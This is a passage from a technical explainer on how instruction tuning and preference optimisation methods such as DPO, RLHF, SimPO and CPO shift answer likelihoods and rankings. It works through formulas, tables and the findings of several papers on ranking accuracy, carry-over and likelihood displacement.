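|---|---|
| Chosen response (the demonstration) | Rises throughout |
| Rejected response to the same prompt | Rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen response | Rise slightly, then fall |
| Chosen response to another training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly than the demonstration |
| Chosen response to a prompt from the test set | Rises slightly, then falls |
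| Unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls, usually sooner |
| Words of the chosen response in random order | Falls throughout |
| Random English words | Falls throughout |

The general trends were the same across five models, and they fit the idea that a demonstration pulls up the scores of other responses, but less so the more they differ from it. Ren and Sutherland used the response that each model gave before tuning as a baseline. Its score declined as training moved the model away from its starting point. The scores of rephrasings of the chosen response declined more slowly than this baseline, while those of rephrasings of the rejected response declined at about the same rate. In a control experiment, they trained a Pythia model on the rejected responses instead, and the pattern reversed. The effect therefore depended on which response was in the training data, not on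 its quality.

The best evidence that style matters to this similarity comes from ChatGPT's rephrasings. Training on one rephrasing raised the scores of others, even if they differed in meaning, and affected them more than it affected the human-preference data's original responses. The timing of the declines also suggests that style matters. The scores of replies to test-set prompts kept rising for longer than those of unrelated sentences, which were mostly descriptive and so less like the question-and-answer style of the demonstrations.

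Ren and Sutherland also found that rephrasings with the same format as a response but a different meaning usually had higher likelihoods than rephrasings with the same meaning but a different format. They took this as a sign that the model might be more sensitive to format than to meaning. This evidence is weaker, because their instructions for the meaning-preserving version asked ChatGPT to use different words wherever possible, and unusual wording lowers a likelihood with or without training. Another of their comparisons suggests that meaning matters too. They repeated the scoring with test-set prompts, which the model had never trained on, to isolate the effect of training on the prompt itself. That effect looked larger for the meaning-preserving rephrasings than for the format-preserving ones.

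### Why the rejected response rises and then falls

Chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt are often similar. In one of Ren and Sutherland's examples, about removing the smell of cigarettes from a room, the chosen response asks the user what happened, and the rejected one asks the user to describe the situation. Both are polite requests for more information in plain English. Early in training, the error signal is large, and the parameter changes that make the chosen response more probable also make the rejected one more probable.

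The error signal then shrinks as the model fits the demonstrations. The demonstrated token in the first example above had a probability of 0.30 and a gradient of −0.70. At a probability of 0.95, the gradient would be −0.05. According to Ren and Sutherland, the indirect upward pull on the rejected response's score weakens until the downward push exceeds it, and the score starts to fall.

This explanation is incomplete, because both pressures come from the same error signal and should weaken together as it shrinks. The balance between them can shift only if the content of the signal also changes. This could plausibly happen if the model first learns what most responses share, such as polite openings and the usual length and tone. The remaining errors would then be mainly at the words that distinguish one response from another, where a rejected response competes with the demonstration. Averages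 over whole responses cannot confirm this, because they don't show which tokens' scores rose or fell.

*ORPO* (2024) reports the same early rise in an older model, OPT-350M. The paper introduced a training method that combines instruction tuning with a penalty on rejected responses. In its pilot study, the model was trained on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's dataset. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses rose together, and those of the rejected responses were sometimes higher. The paper gives this as a reason for adding the penalty.

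### Why answers to other questions keep rising

In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the score of the chosen response to a different training prompt never began to fall, even though that response is often irrelevant to the prompt being scored. Training on the correct response to the scored prompt raises its score, as it does for any reply in the same style. Training also raises the probability of exactly these tokens after the response's own prompt, and part of that increase carries over because the model uses the same parameters for both prompts. The reply from the test set gets only the first of these increases, which is why its score eventually falls.

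Ren and Sutherland offer this as a possible explanation for one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases from the answer to another. Ren gives the example of a request for Python code to calculate an F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy. The model imports a function called "fscore", which doesn't exist in the library. The name could have come from informal discussions of the same topic. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the experiments measured the likelihoods of prepared responses, not how often the models hallucinated. The carry-over should be strongest between similar prompts, and Ren suggests that more explicit prompts might reduce it.

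Carry-over can also change what a model writes. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a model learned a single text whose key word was "vermilion". It then called human skin, polluted water and sand vermilion, in place of answers it had previously given with high certainty. Of the many pre-training measurements the study tested, the key word's initial probability had the most robust correlation with how far the word spread. Here one colour displaced others, so carry-over reordered answers that had the same form.

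### Average scores in larger models

Ren and Sutherland trained models with fewer than three billion parameters repeatedly on a small dataset. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* covers models of up to eight billion parameters and up to 150,000 examples from Tülu-v2, a mixture of instruction data. It compares the average log-probability per token that the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B assign to the prompts and, separately, to the responses given those prompts.

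The base models gave the responses higher average probabilities than the prompts. After ordinary instruction tuning, the prompts became less probable in all three models, although prompt tokens had no weight in the loss. The average probabilities of the responses, which training was meant to raise, hardly changed except in Mistral.

This doesn't contradict the large increases in Ren and Sutherland's experiment. They trained for several passes over 5,000 examples and reported totals for whole responses, whereas the Tülu-v2 models were trained for one pass over a much larger set, and their results are averages per token. A gain of 0.1 nats per token would be hard to see in a plot of such averages, but over a 200-token response it adds up to 20 nats, which multiplies the probability of the response by nearly 500 million.

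Training also lowers the scores of the prompts, even though the loss does not include them. This is probably because users' requests differ in style from assistants' replies, so parameter changes that make the replies more probable make the requests less probable. According to the study, this might make the model worse at understanding instructions.

It also tested a weighted loss, with one weight for prompt tokens and another for response tokens:

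weighted loss = −[prompt weight × log P(prompt) + response weight × log P(response | prompt)] ÷ number of tokens with non-zero weight

The prompt and response weights each took one of six values from 0 to 1. Ordinary instruction tuning uses a prompt weight of 0 and a response weight of 1. With the weights that gave the best benchmark results, the average log-probability of the prompts rose to about that of the responses in Gemma and Llama. It barely changed in Mistral, where the best prompt weight was 0. The responses were about as probable as after ordinary tuning, or less probable.

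Across 15 combinations of model and training data, the best weights gave an average relative improvement of 6.55% on benchmarks. That figure overstates the improvement because it uses the best of 35 settings, selected on the same benchmarks. The result still shows that a model can perform better without giving the demonstrated responses higher likelihoods. Computing the loss only on the prompts also improved instruction following in many cases.

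### Which changes of rank are predictable

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) trained models on responses without their instructions, so the models could learn what a good response looks like but not which instruction it belongs to. They still learned to follow instructions. The base models must already have contained much of the link between an instruction and a suitable response, and training made the whole class of assistant-like responses more probable.

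This suggests that tuning should move answers in the style of the demonstrations up together, while leaving the order within each style roughly as it was in the base model. Suppose developers tune the model from the earlier examples on full-sentence answers to questions unrelated to Australia, and this raises the probability of "The" as the first token from 0.10 to 0.60, while lowering "Canberra" from 0.40 to 0.16 and "Sydney" from 0.20 to 0.08. If all later tokens keep their probabilities, the log-likelihoods change as follows.

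| Answer | Base log-likelihood | Rank | Tuned log-likelihood | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | −1.02 | 1 | −1.94 | 2 |
| Sydney. | −1.71 | 2 | −2.63 | 3 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | −2.86 | 3 | −1.07 | 1 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | −5.00 | 4 | −3.21 | 4 |

The ranking reverses in two of the six pairs, each of which contains a short answer and a sentence. The log-odds stay at 0.69 nats between the two short answers and at 2.14 nats between the two sentences, so the model has not become any better at telling the right city from the wrong one. But on a test that listed only "Sydney." and the correct sentence, its answer would change from wrong to right.

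Real tuning also changes the later tokens, so the order within a style can change too. The demonstrations may include the relevant fact, or related facts from which the model generalises. Training on an unrelated example can also favour one answer by accident, and a small shift is enough to reverse a near-tie. None of these effects depends on which of two untrained answers people would prefer. This helps to explain why training on preferred answers barely raises ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher likelihood. Instruction tuning does avoid the squeezing effect, in which training pushes an unlikely answer down and probability moves to the output that was already most likely.

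The ranking of answers can shift a lot even when every candidate is a single word, so that format gives none an advantage. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also to pick any word. When asked to pick any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time, although it ranked 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 words they gave. Parikh then followed three open training pipelines stage by stage. Instruction tuning was the stage that moved answers the most towards those that most models give, and "serendipity" became the top answer at that stage.

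Parikh connects these results with work on the same pipelines that describes instruction tuning as amplifying tendencies the base model already has. If that is right, many of the changes should be predictable from the base model's ranking. The rise of "serendipity" is harder to predict, and a forecast based only on style would have missed it.

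## How far preference optimisation can reorder answers, and how often it does

Preference data label one answer as worse than another, so preference optimisation has information about their order that instruction tuning lacks. However, under its usual objective, the new ranking also depends on the model's ranking before preference optimisation. An exact formula gives the log-odds between any two answers after perfect training, and so identifies which pairs should switch order. Trained models reverse far fewer pairs than the formula predicts.

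### The optimum under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximises the reward of the model's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

average reward − beta × KL(tuned model, reference model)

Both terms are averages over responses sampled from the tuned model. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, derives the model that maximises this quantity. The KL divergence is the average of log (P_tuned ÷ P_ref), so the two terms combine into a single average. Dividing by beta and changing the sign turns the problem into minimising

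average of log [P_tuned(answer) ÷ (P_ref(answer) × e^(reward ÷ beta))]

The denominator is the reference model's probability for the answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't add up to one across all answers, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution. Z doesn't depend on the tuned model, so the division changes the objective only by a constant. What remains is the KL divergence between the tuned model and this distribution, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible model is therefore

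P_optimal(answer | prompt) = P_ref(answer | prompt) × e^(reward ÷ beta) ÷ Z

Taking logarithms and subtracting one answer's result from another's removes Z:

optimal log-odds of A over B = reference log-odds of A over B + (reward of A − reward of B) ÷ beta

The tuned model's log-odds between two answers are the reference model's log-odds plus a correction that depends only on the answers' rewards and beta. If the two rewards are equal, the log-odds are the same as in the reference model.

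### When the order reverses

Suppose the reference model ranks a worse answer, B, above a better one, A, and call B's lead in nats the deficit. The optimal model puts A ahead only if

(reward of A − reward of B) ÷ beta > deficit

The reward difference comes from people's choices. The usual reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−reward difference)). If 80% of raters prefer A, the reward difference is log (0.80 ÷ 0.20), or 1.39. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, combine this with the optimum above:

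shift in log-odds = log [share preferring A ÷ (1 − share preferring A)] ÷ beta

| Share of raters who prefer A | Reward difference | Shift at beta 0.01 (nats) | Shift at beta 0.1 | Shift at beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 40.5 | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 138.6 | 13.9 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 294.4 | 29.4 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 459.5 | 46.0 | 4.60 |

With 80% agreement and a beta of 0.1, the probability of A relative to B rises by a factor of about a million, or 13.9 nats. This reverses a deficit of 1.4 nats and leaves A ahead by 12.5. Even perfect training would not reverse a deficit of 20 nats, because B starts out about 485 million times as probable as A and is still about 460 times as probable afterwards.

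In the example about Australia's capital, "Sydney." leads "I am not sure." by 3.51 nats. At a beta of 0.1, the hedge overtakes the wrong city if more than about 59% of raters prefer the hedge. At a beta of 1, the threshold is about 97%.

Lowering beta therefore allows more reversals, but it also lets the model move further from the reference model, where Lambert warns it can over-optimise the reward. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) prove a condition of the same form for their own family of losses, expressed as an upper limit on beta. The limit is the smallest ratio of learned reward difference to deficit among the pairs that the reference model orders wrongly, so a single pair can determine it for a whole dataset. The pair with 80% agreement and a deficit of 20 nats would need a beta below 0.07.

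### From the optimum to the DPO loss

DPO does without a reward model by running the derivation backwards. Solving the formula for the optimal model gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

reward = beta × log (P_optimal ÷ P_ref) + beta × log Z

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. Replacing the optimal model with the model in training, and maximising the probability of the raters' choices, leads to the DPO loss for one pair:

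DPO loss = −log σ(beta × (tuned log-odds − reference log-odds))

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), and both log-odds are those of the preferred answer over the dispreferred one. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference term as an offset for each example that stays constant during training. The tuned model usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so the two log-odds are equal at first and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, for every pair, whichever answer ranks higher.

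Because the loss depends on the change in log-odds, accuracy can be measured in two ways. Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward, meaning that its log-odds over the other answer are higher than under the reference model. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the preferred answer is more probable. If training raises the log-odds from −20 to −10, the pair counts as correct for implicit-reward accuracy but wrong for ranking accuracy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that both answers may have become less probable during training.

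Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy can differ widely. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that, after DPO, the order by implicit reward and the order by likelihood agree only about 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, not from their ratio to the reference model's. High "reward accuracy" in a training log is therefore weak evidence that the model now ranks the preferred answers first.

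### How far the loss must fall

Chen and colleagues also prove how low the loss on a pair must go before its order reverses. When the two answers tie, the tuned log-odds are zero, so the loss is −log σ(beta × deficit). The table gives this threshold for a beta of 0.1, along with the weight that the DPO gradient places on the pair at that point. This weight starts at 0.5 for every pair.

| Deficit in the reference model (nats) | Loss at which the order reverses | Gradient weight at the tie |
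|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1.4 | 0.626 | 0.465 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair with a deficit of 1.4 nats reverses after a small fall in the loss, to 0.626. A pair with a deficit of 20 nats reverses only when the loss reaches 0.127, by which point the gradient has fallen to about a quarter of its initial strength. If 80% of the labels favour the preferred answer, the loss on those labels settles at 0.223, because reducing it further would raise the loss on the other 20% enough to increase the average. At this optimum, the loss is low enough to reverse the first pair but not the second.

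Yuan and colleagues call the fading gradient "premature satisfaction". In their example, beta is 1 and tuning has raised the log-odds from −3 in the reference model to −1. The order is still wrong, but the gradient's weight has dropped to 0.119. At the more common beta of 0.1, the weight would still be 0.45, so premature satisfaction matters mainly for pairs with deficits of tens of nats, which are common with whole responses.

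Most datasets have only one label for each pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the log-odds rise and never reaches a minimum, so DPO would eventually reverse every pair the model can reverse. Whether it does in practice depends on when the developers stop training.

Some related losses have a finite target. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) penalises the squared difference between the change in log-odds and a fixed margin, 1 ÷ (2 × tau), where tau is a setting similar to beta. With a tau of 0.1, the margin is 5 nats, so a preferred answer that starts 6 nats behind is still 1 nat behind when the loss is zero.

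### How often trained models get the order right

Chen and colleagues were the first to measure how released models compare with this theory. They computed the ranking accuracy of open models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. To calculate the accuracy of a perfectly trained model, they needed to know how many raters preferred each answer, so they used the AlpacaFarm validation set, which records several people's votes on each pair. They didn't know the beta used to train every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table shows the median result as the ideal accuracy.

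| Tuned model | Length-normalised accuracy | Ideal | Raw accuracy | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The raw figures are below 50% partly because people tend to prefer longer answers, which have lower likelihoods. Normalising for length raises the figures only slightly above chance.

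The ideal figures are probably too high. When all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set the share for the other answer to 0.001, which implies a reward difference of 6.9. But if 80% of people prefer an answer, four randomly chosen raters will all prefer it 41% of the time, even though the true reward difference is only 1.39. The length-normalised ideal also adds the whole shift to a per-token average, although the formula applies to totals. The raw ideal is also hard to reconcile with the formula, because its median corresponds to a beta of 1. At that beta, even a unanimous vote moves the log-odds by only 6.9 nats, and the log-probabilities of whole responses often differ by much more than that. The measured accuracies don't depend on any of these choices.

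The same paper's appendix can be used to compare tuned models with their predecessors, which are the base models for Gemma and Llama and the instruction-tuned models for Tülu and Zephyr. All figures are length-normalised accuracies before and after tuning. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant, and SHP consists of Reddit replies.

| Model family | HH-RLHF, test set | SHP, test set | AlpacaFarm |
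|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.9 → 52.5 | 43.0 → 44.1 | 53.6 → 55.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.1 → 52.0 | 44.9 → 43.9 | 53.0 → 53.4 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 51.8 → 51.4 | 44.4 → 45.3 | 53.2 → 53.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 49.5 → 50.9 | 43.9 → 42.5 | 54.5 → 54.3 |

The appendix gives 55.6% for the tuned Gemma, while the paper's main comparison gives 54%. An accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and 11 of the 12 changes are smaller than that. Five of them are negative. The table gives only net changes, so it doesn't show how many pairs the models reordered. A model that corrected 100 pairs and reversed 100 others it had ranked correctly would show no change. The developers may also have trained the models on other preference data, in which case the tests measure how well that training generalised.

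### Counting reversals during training

Chen and colleagues counted reversals directly. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each model, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. They grouped the pairs by whether the reference model and the model in training ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run they present in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs when validation loss was lowest. Accuracy rose substantially only long after that, when the model was already overfitting.

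The training loss still fell steadily, mostly because the model widened the gap between the preferred and rejected answers in pairs it already ranked correctly. A given increase in log-odds lowers the loss equally, whichever answer the model ranked higher at the start. At the best checkpoint, most of the correctly ranked pairs were ones the reference model had also ranked correctly.

Some of the deficits were very large. In one pair, the preferred response is a long paragraph about choosing a VPN service and the dispreferred one is "You're welcome." The reference model favoured the short reply by 457.6 nats, largely because it is short. At a beta of 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ to reverse the ranking. After training, the loss averaged 3.05 over three seeds, above its starting value of 0.693, so training had widened the gap in favour of the short reply.

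This last result shows that a fading gradient cannot be the whole explanation, since the gradient on a pair grows when its loss rises. The optimum formula assumes that the model can adjust each pair independently. Real models use the same parameters for all pairs, so one pair's update can undo another's, much as training on one answer carries over to others in instruction tuning.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows this problem in a toy model with three answers and a single parameter, which can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. The model starts with equal probabilities. The reported averages are consistent with true rewards of about 1, 2 and 0, so the second answer is the best. After DPO, the probabilities were 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, which put the best answer last and made the average reward lower than before training. When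 each pair of answers appeared equally often in the data, DPO instead raised the best answer's probability to 0.48. The final order in this limited model therefore depended on how often the dataset compared each pair. A large language model is far more flexible, but it also has far more possible responses to rank.

### Measurements on newer models

Haldar and colleagues repeated this kind of measurement on base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, each of five instruction-tuned models wrote a response, and a reward model ranked the responses. The researchers kept only prompts with clear gaps between the scores, then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the reward model's ranking with each trained model's ranking by length-normalised likelihood.

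Before DPO, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a correlation of 0.031, close to that of a random order. Ordinary DPO raised it to 0.100, and a version that trains on the whole ranking at once raised it to 0.113. That version uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers. For two other models, ordinary DPO raised the correlation from −0.043 to 0.042 and from 0.439 to 0.448.

Haldar and colleagues' own losses did better. They treat training as distinguishing higher-ranked responses from lower-ranked ones, and differ in how they measure the distance between the two groups. The best loss raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's correlation to 0.165 and its ranking accuracy from 51.6% to 56.7%. Five responses form ten pairs, so this is a net gain of about one correctly ordered pair for every two prompts. The model's most probable response was the best of the five 28.9% of the time, compared with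 23.9% before training and 20% by chance.

These gains are clearer than those in the 2024 tables, but the conditions were favourable. The data exclude close comparisons. The models also had no earlier instruction tuning, so part of the gain may come from learning what an assistant's response looks like.

Better reference models don't remove the problem either. Yuan and colleagues computed the log-odds of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback under the base Llama 3 8B, an instruction-tuned version, and a version trained with SimPO, a preference loss that works directly on likelihoods. The stronger versions ranked fewer pairs in the wrong order, but even the SimPO version got about 45% of them wrong.

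### When DPO and RLHF favour different answers

The derivation of DPO from the RLHF objective gave rise to the common claim that the two methods are equivalent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that this holds only if every pair in the data satisfies

reference log-odds > −(reward difference ÷ beta)

This is another form of the reversal condition, and it means that RLHF's optimum must rank every preferred answer first. Where the condition fails, RLHF's optimum ranks the preferred answer lower, because the extra reward doesn't outweigh the KL penalty. The DPO loss for the same pair keeps falling as the preferred answer's log-odds rise, so it approaches its minimum only as they go to infinity, which puts the preferred answer far ahead.

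The proof assumes that each pair has one fixed label. Under that assumption, DPO's minimum is at infinity even for pairs that satisfy the condition, whereas RLHF's is always finite. The condition therefore determines whether the two methods favour the same answer, but the margin by which they favour it can still differ. If the labels instead occur in the raters' true proportions, Chen and colleagues' result shows that both methods have the same optimum, even for pairs that stay in the wrong order.

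Yang and colleagues are concerned in practice with models that stop partway through reordering a pair of answers. They define an undesirable solution space, in which the preferred answer has gained on the other since the reference model but is still less probable. For example, a pair ends there if the preferred answer's log-probability minus the other's rises from −20 to −10 nats. By then DPO's loss has fallen and its gradient has weakened, so many pairs stay in this region.

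With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a beta of 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. This figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average correction (reward difference divided by beta) was only 0.20 nats, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the better response just 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores probably don't match real rater agreement. If raters preferred the better response 80% of the time on every pair, the correction would be 13.9 nats. The reference log-odds have a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, so if they are roughly normally distributed, the condition would still fail for about a third of pairs.

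As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO). It adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards higher log-odds for the preferred answer. In the loss, this term becomes a margin by which the tuned model must beat the reference model:

CPO loss = −log σ(beta × (tuned log-odds − reference log-odds) − margin)

margin = gamma × [1 ÷ P_ref(preferred) + 1 ÷ P_ref(dispreferred)]

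With a large enough gamma, the optimum provably ranks the preferred answer first in every training pair. The margin cannot be applied literally to long responses, because their tiny probabilities would make it extremely large. A working version must rescale those probabilities.

The experiments compare methods by win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline model's. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are sets of user requests for which a language model judges the responses. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long responses.

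| Method, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference optimisation | 14.2% | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 24.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 23.5% | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 25.2% | 26.6% | 32.6% |

CPO's lead over DPO is small on AlpacaEval 2 and larger on Arena-Hard, where the two methods' 90% confidence intervals don't overlap, although CPO's and SimPO's do. Yang and colleagues used a gamma of 0.25, which was the best of the seven values they tested on AlpacaEval 2, so the scores on that benchmark may be slightly too high.

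Yang and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by making the reference model worse. They fine-tuned it on dispreferred responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, after which the condition failed for 53% to 60% of pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rate was between 15% and 17% in these runs, and CPO's was between 24% and 28%. CPO's lead was large in every run, at 10.4, 11.9 and 8.4 points respectively, but it was smallest where the condition failed most often. The results support CPO as a remedy for a poor reference model, but they don't show that its benefit grows with the number of wrongly ordered pairs.

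### Better responses without reversals

Low ranking accuracy matters less if users see only responses sampled from the model, because these can improve without any pair of answers changing order. Suppose a reference model gives a total probability of 0.40 to 1,000 equally probable good answers and 0.60 to 10 equally probable bad ones, so each bad answer is 150 times as probable as each good one. If training raises the log-odds of every good answer over every bad one by 2 nats, the probability of sampling a good answer rises from 0.40 to 0.83. Each bad answer is still about 20 times as probable as each good one, so the ranking accuracy for pairs of one good and one bad answer is zero both before and after training.

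Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality, because a model could score perfectly by becoming a good classifier of preference data and still write poor text. They tested how ranking accuracy relates to win rate on Pythia 2.8B, using GPT-4 to compare 500 of its responses to training prompts with those of the reference model. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the parameters moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

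In another experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference term in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2, training a model at each of nine settings. When the factor was at least 1.25, giving the reference model more influence than in ordinary DPO, ranking accuracy and response quality moved in the same direction. At lower factors, higher ranking accuracy could come with worse responses. They suspect that pushing the log-odds too hard damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining, but they didn't test this explanation.

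The newer results also show that training can improve a model's correlation with the target ranking without making its responses beat the base model's more than half the time. All the ranked methods that Haldar and colleagues tested improved the correlation. But when they compared each trained model's responses with its base model's, the Plackett–Luce version of DPO won 68.9% of the time with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters and 48.6% with one of 8 billion. With the best of their own loss functions, the same two models won 94.8% and 55.3% of the time.

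### Removing the reference model, or replacing it

Since the reference term is what keeps wrong orders in place, several methods drop it. SimPO's loss compares the two answers' average log-probabilities per token and requires the preferred one to lead by a margin:

SimPO loss = −log σ(beta × (average for preferred − average for dispreferred) − margin)

SimPO's gradient stays strong until the preferred answer is ahead, so it trains directly for length-normalised ranking accuracy. Neither SimPO nor ORPO uses a reference model. According to Yuan and colleagues, this makes training less robust because nothing holds the model near its starting point.

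Their own method keeps the reference term for pairs the reference model ranks correctly and sets it to zero for the others. In their example with a beta of 1, this raises the gradient weight from 0.119 to 0.731. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, across base and instruction-tuned versions of two model families. Yang and colleagues tested what appears to be the same change as a baseline and got a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. Their test doesn't show whether the change improved on DPO, because they give no DPO result from that judge with an unspoiled reference model.

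Another argument is that the reference term is correct as it stands, and that low ranking accuracy can be the right outcome. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that preference labels could describe either the target model or the change needed to get there from the reference model. Suppose the reference log-odds of A over B are 2 nats and the ideal is 0.5, so A should stay ahead, but by less. Labels that describe the change would favour B about 82% of the time. With a beta of 1, DPO then reaches exactly 0.5, but this counts as an error in ranking accuracy because A still ranks above B. A loss designed to put B first would overshoot the ideal.

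Won and colleagues prove that if labels describe the change in this way, DPO's implicit reward is the only form that recovers the target. In a synthetic test built to meet that assumption, DPO came closer to the target than SimPO, ORPO and two other losses. They also conclude that real instruction-following data fit this interpretation better than the alternative. If so, some of the pairs that Chen and colleagues counted as wrong may have been ranked as they should be, though this wouldn't explain the pairs whose log-odds moved in the wrong direction.

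When preference data are on-policy, meaning sampled from the model in training, the comparisons concern text that the model is likely to write, so changing the log-odds between those responses directly affects what users see. On-policy data don't change the formula for the optimum, however. RLHF samples all its responses on-policy, and its optimum still contains the reference log-odds in full. Lambert reports that including some on-policy responses helps DPO, but he also cites the later finding from the delta-learning work that the quality gap between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

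Repeated rounds can get past the limit if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, because the shifts in log-odds then add up. At a beta of 0.1 and 80% agreement, a deficit of 20 nats shrinks to 6.1 after one perfectly trained round and becomes a lead of 7.7 after two. Chen and colleagues recommend iterative methods of this kind, as well as stronger reference models.

Current training recipes vary in how much they rely on DPO. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the recent open models that use DPO or a variant, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning. He thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most leading laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. He also thinks the choice of preference loss matters much less than the base model and the data.

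## Why the preferred answer can lose probability

Preference optimisation widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers, but it doesn't control how probable either one becomes. In many DPO runs the preferred answer becomes less probable, and the rejected one falls further. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, and define it as a fall in the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. Because probabilities add up to one, other answers must gain what these two lose, and those can be answers that nobody compared or labelled.

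### A loss that depends only on the gap

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-likelihood of −100 and the rejected answer −102. Training can widen the gap to 20 nats in several ways:

| Outcome | Preferred | Rejected | Gap | DPO loss at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −102 | 2 | 0.693 |
| Both rise | −80 | −100 | 20 | 0.153 |
| Only the rejected answer falls | −100 | −120 | 20 | 0.153 |
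| Both fall | −110 | −130 | 20 | 0.153 |

In the last row, the preferred answer is about 22,000 times less probable than before training, yet the loss is as low as in the other two outcomes. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination. Adding the same constant to the log-likelihoods of both answers leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient also shrinks once the gap between the two log-likelihoods is wide, so nothing in the loss raises the preferred answer's probability again.

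The DPO loss is even consistent with an objective that favours lowering the preferred answer's probability. RLHF penalises departures from the reference model over all possible answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective that applies the penalty only to answers in the dataset. The best model under that objective lowers every dataset answer to at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability, provided that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Most datasets contain only two answers per prompt, so this condition is easy to meet. The proof describes optimal solutions and doesn't predict which of the outcomes permitted by the loss a training run will reach.

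When the answers are sampled from the reference model, tuning lowers their log-likelihood on average. The expected change is minus the KL divergence KL(reference ‖ tuned), which is never positive. If half the samples are preferred and half rejected, the average log-likelihood of the preferred half can still rise, but only if that of the rejected half falls by more. This doesn't explain why the preferred answers so often fall too.

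### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland trace the missing probability with the same softmax arithmetic that describes instruction tuning, run in reverse. A step of size 1 against a token lowers its logit by one minus its probability, and raises every other token's logit by that token's own probability. Here is such a step against "Perth", in a model that is confident and wrong about Australia's capital:

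| Option | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.957 | +0.06 |
| Canberra | 0.06 | +0.06 | 0.028 | −0.78 |
| Melbourne | 0.03 | +0.03 | 0.013 | −0.81 |
| Perth (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | −1.83 |

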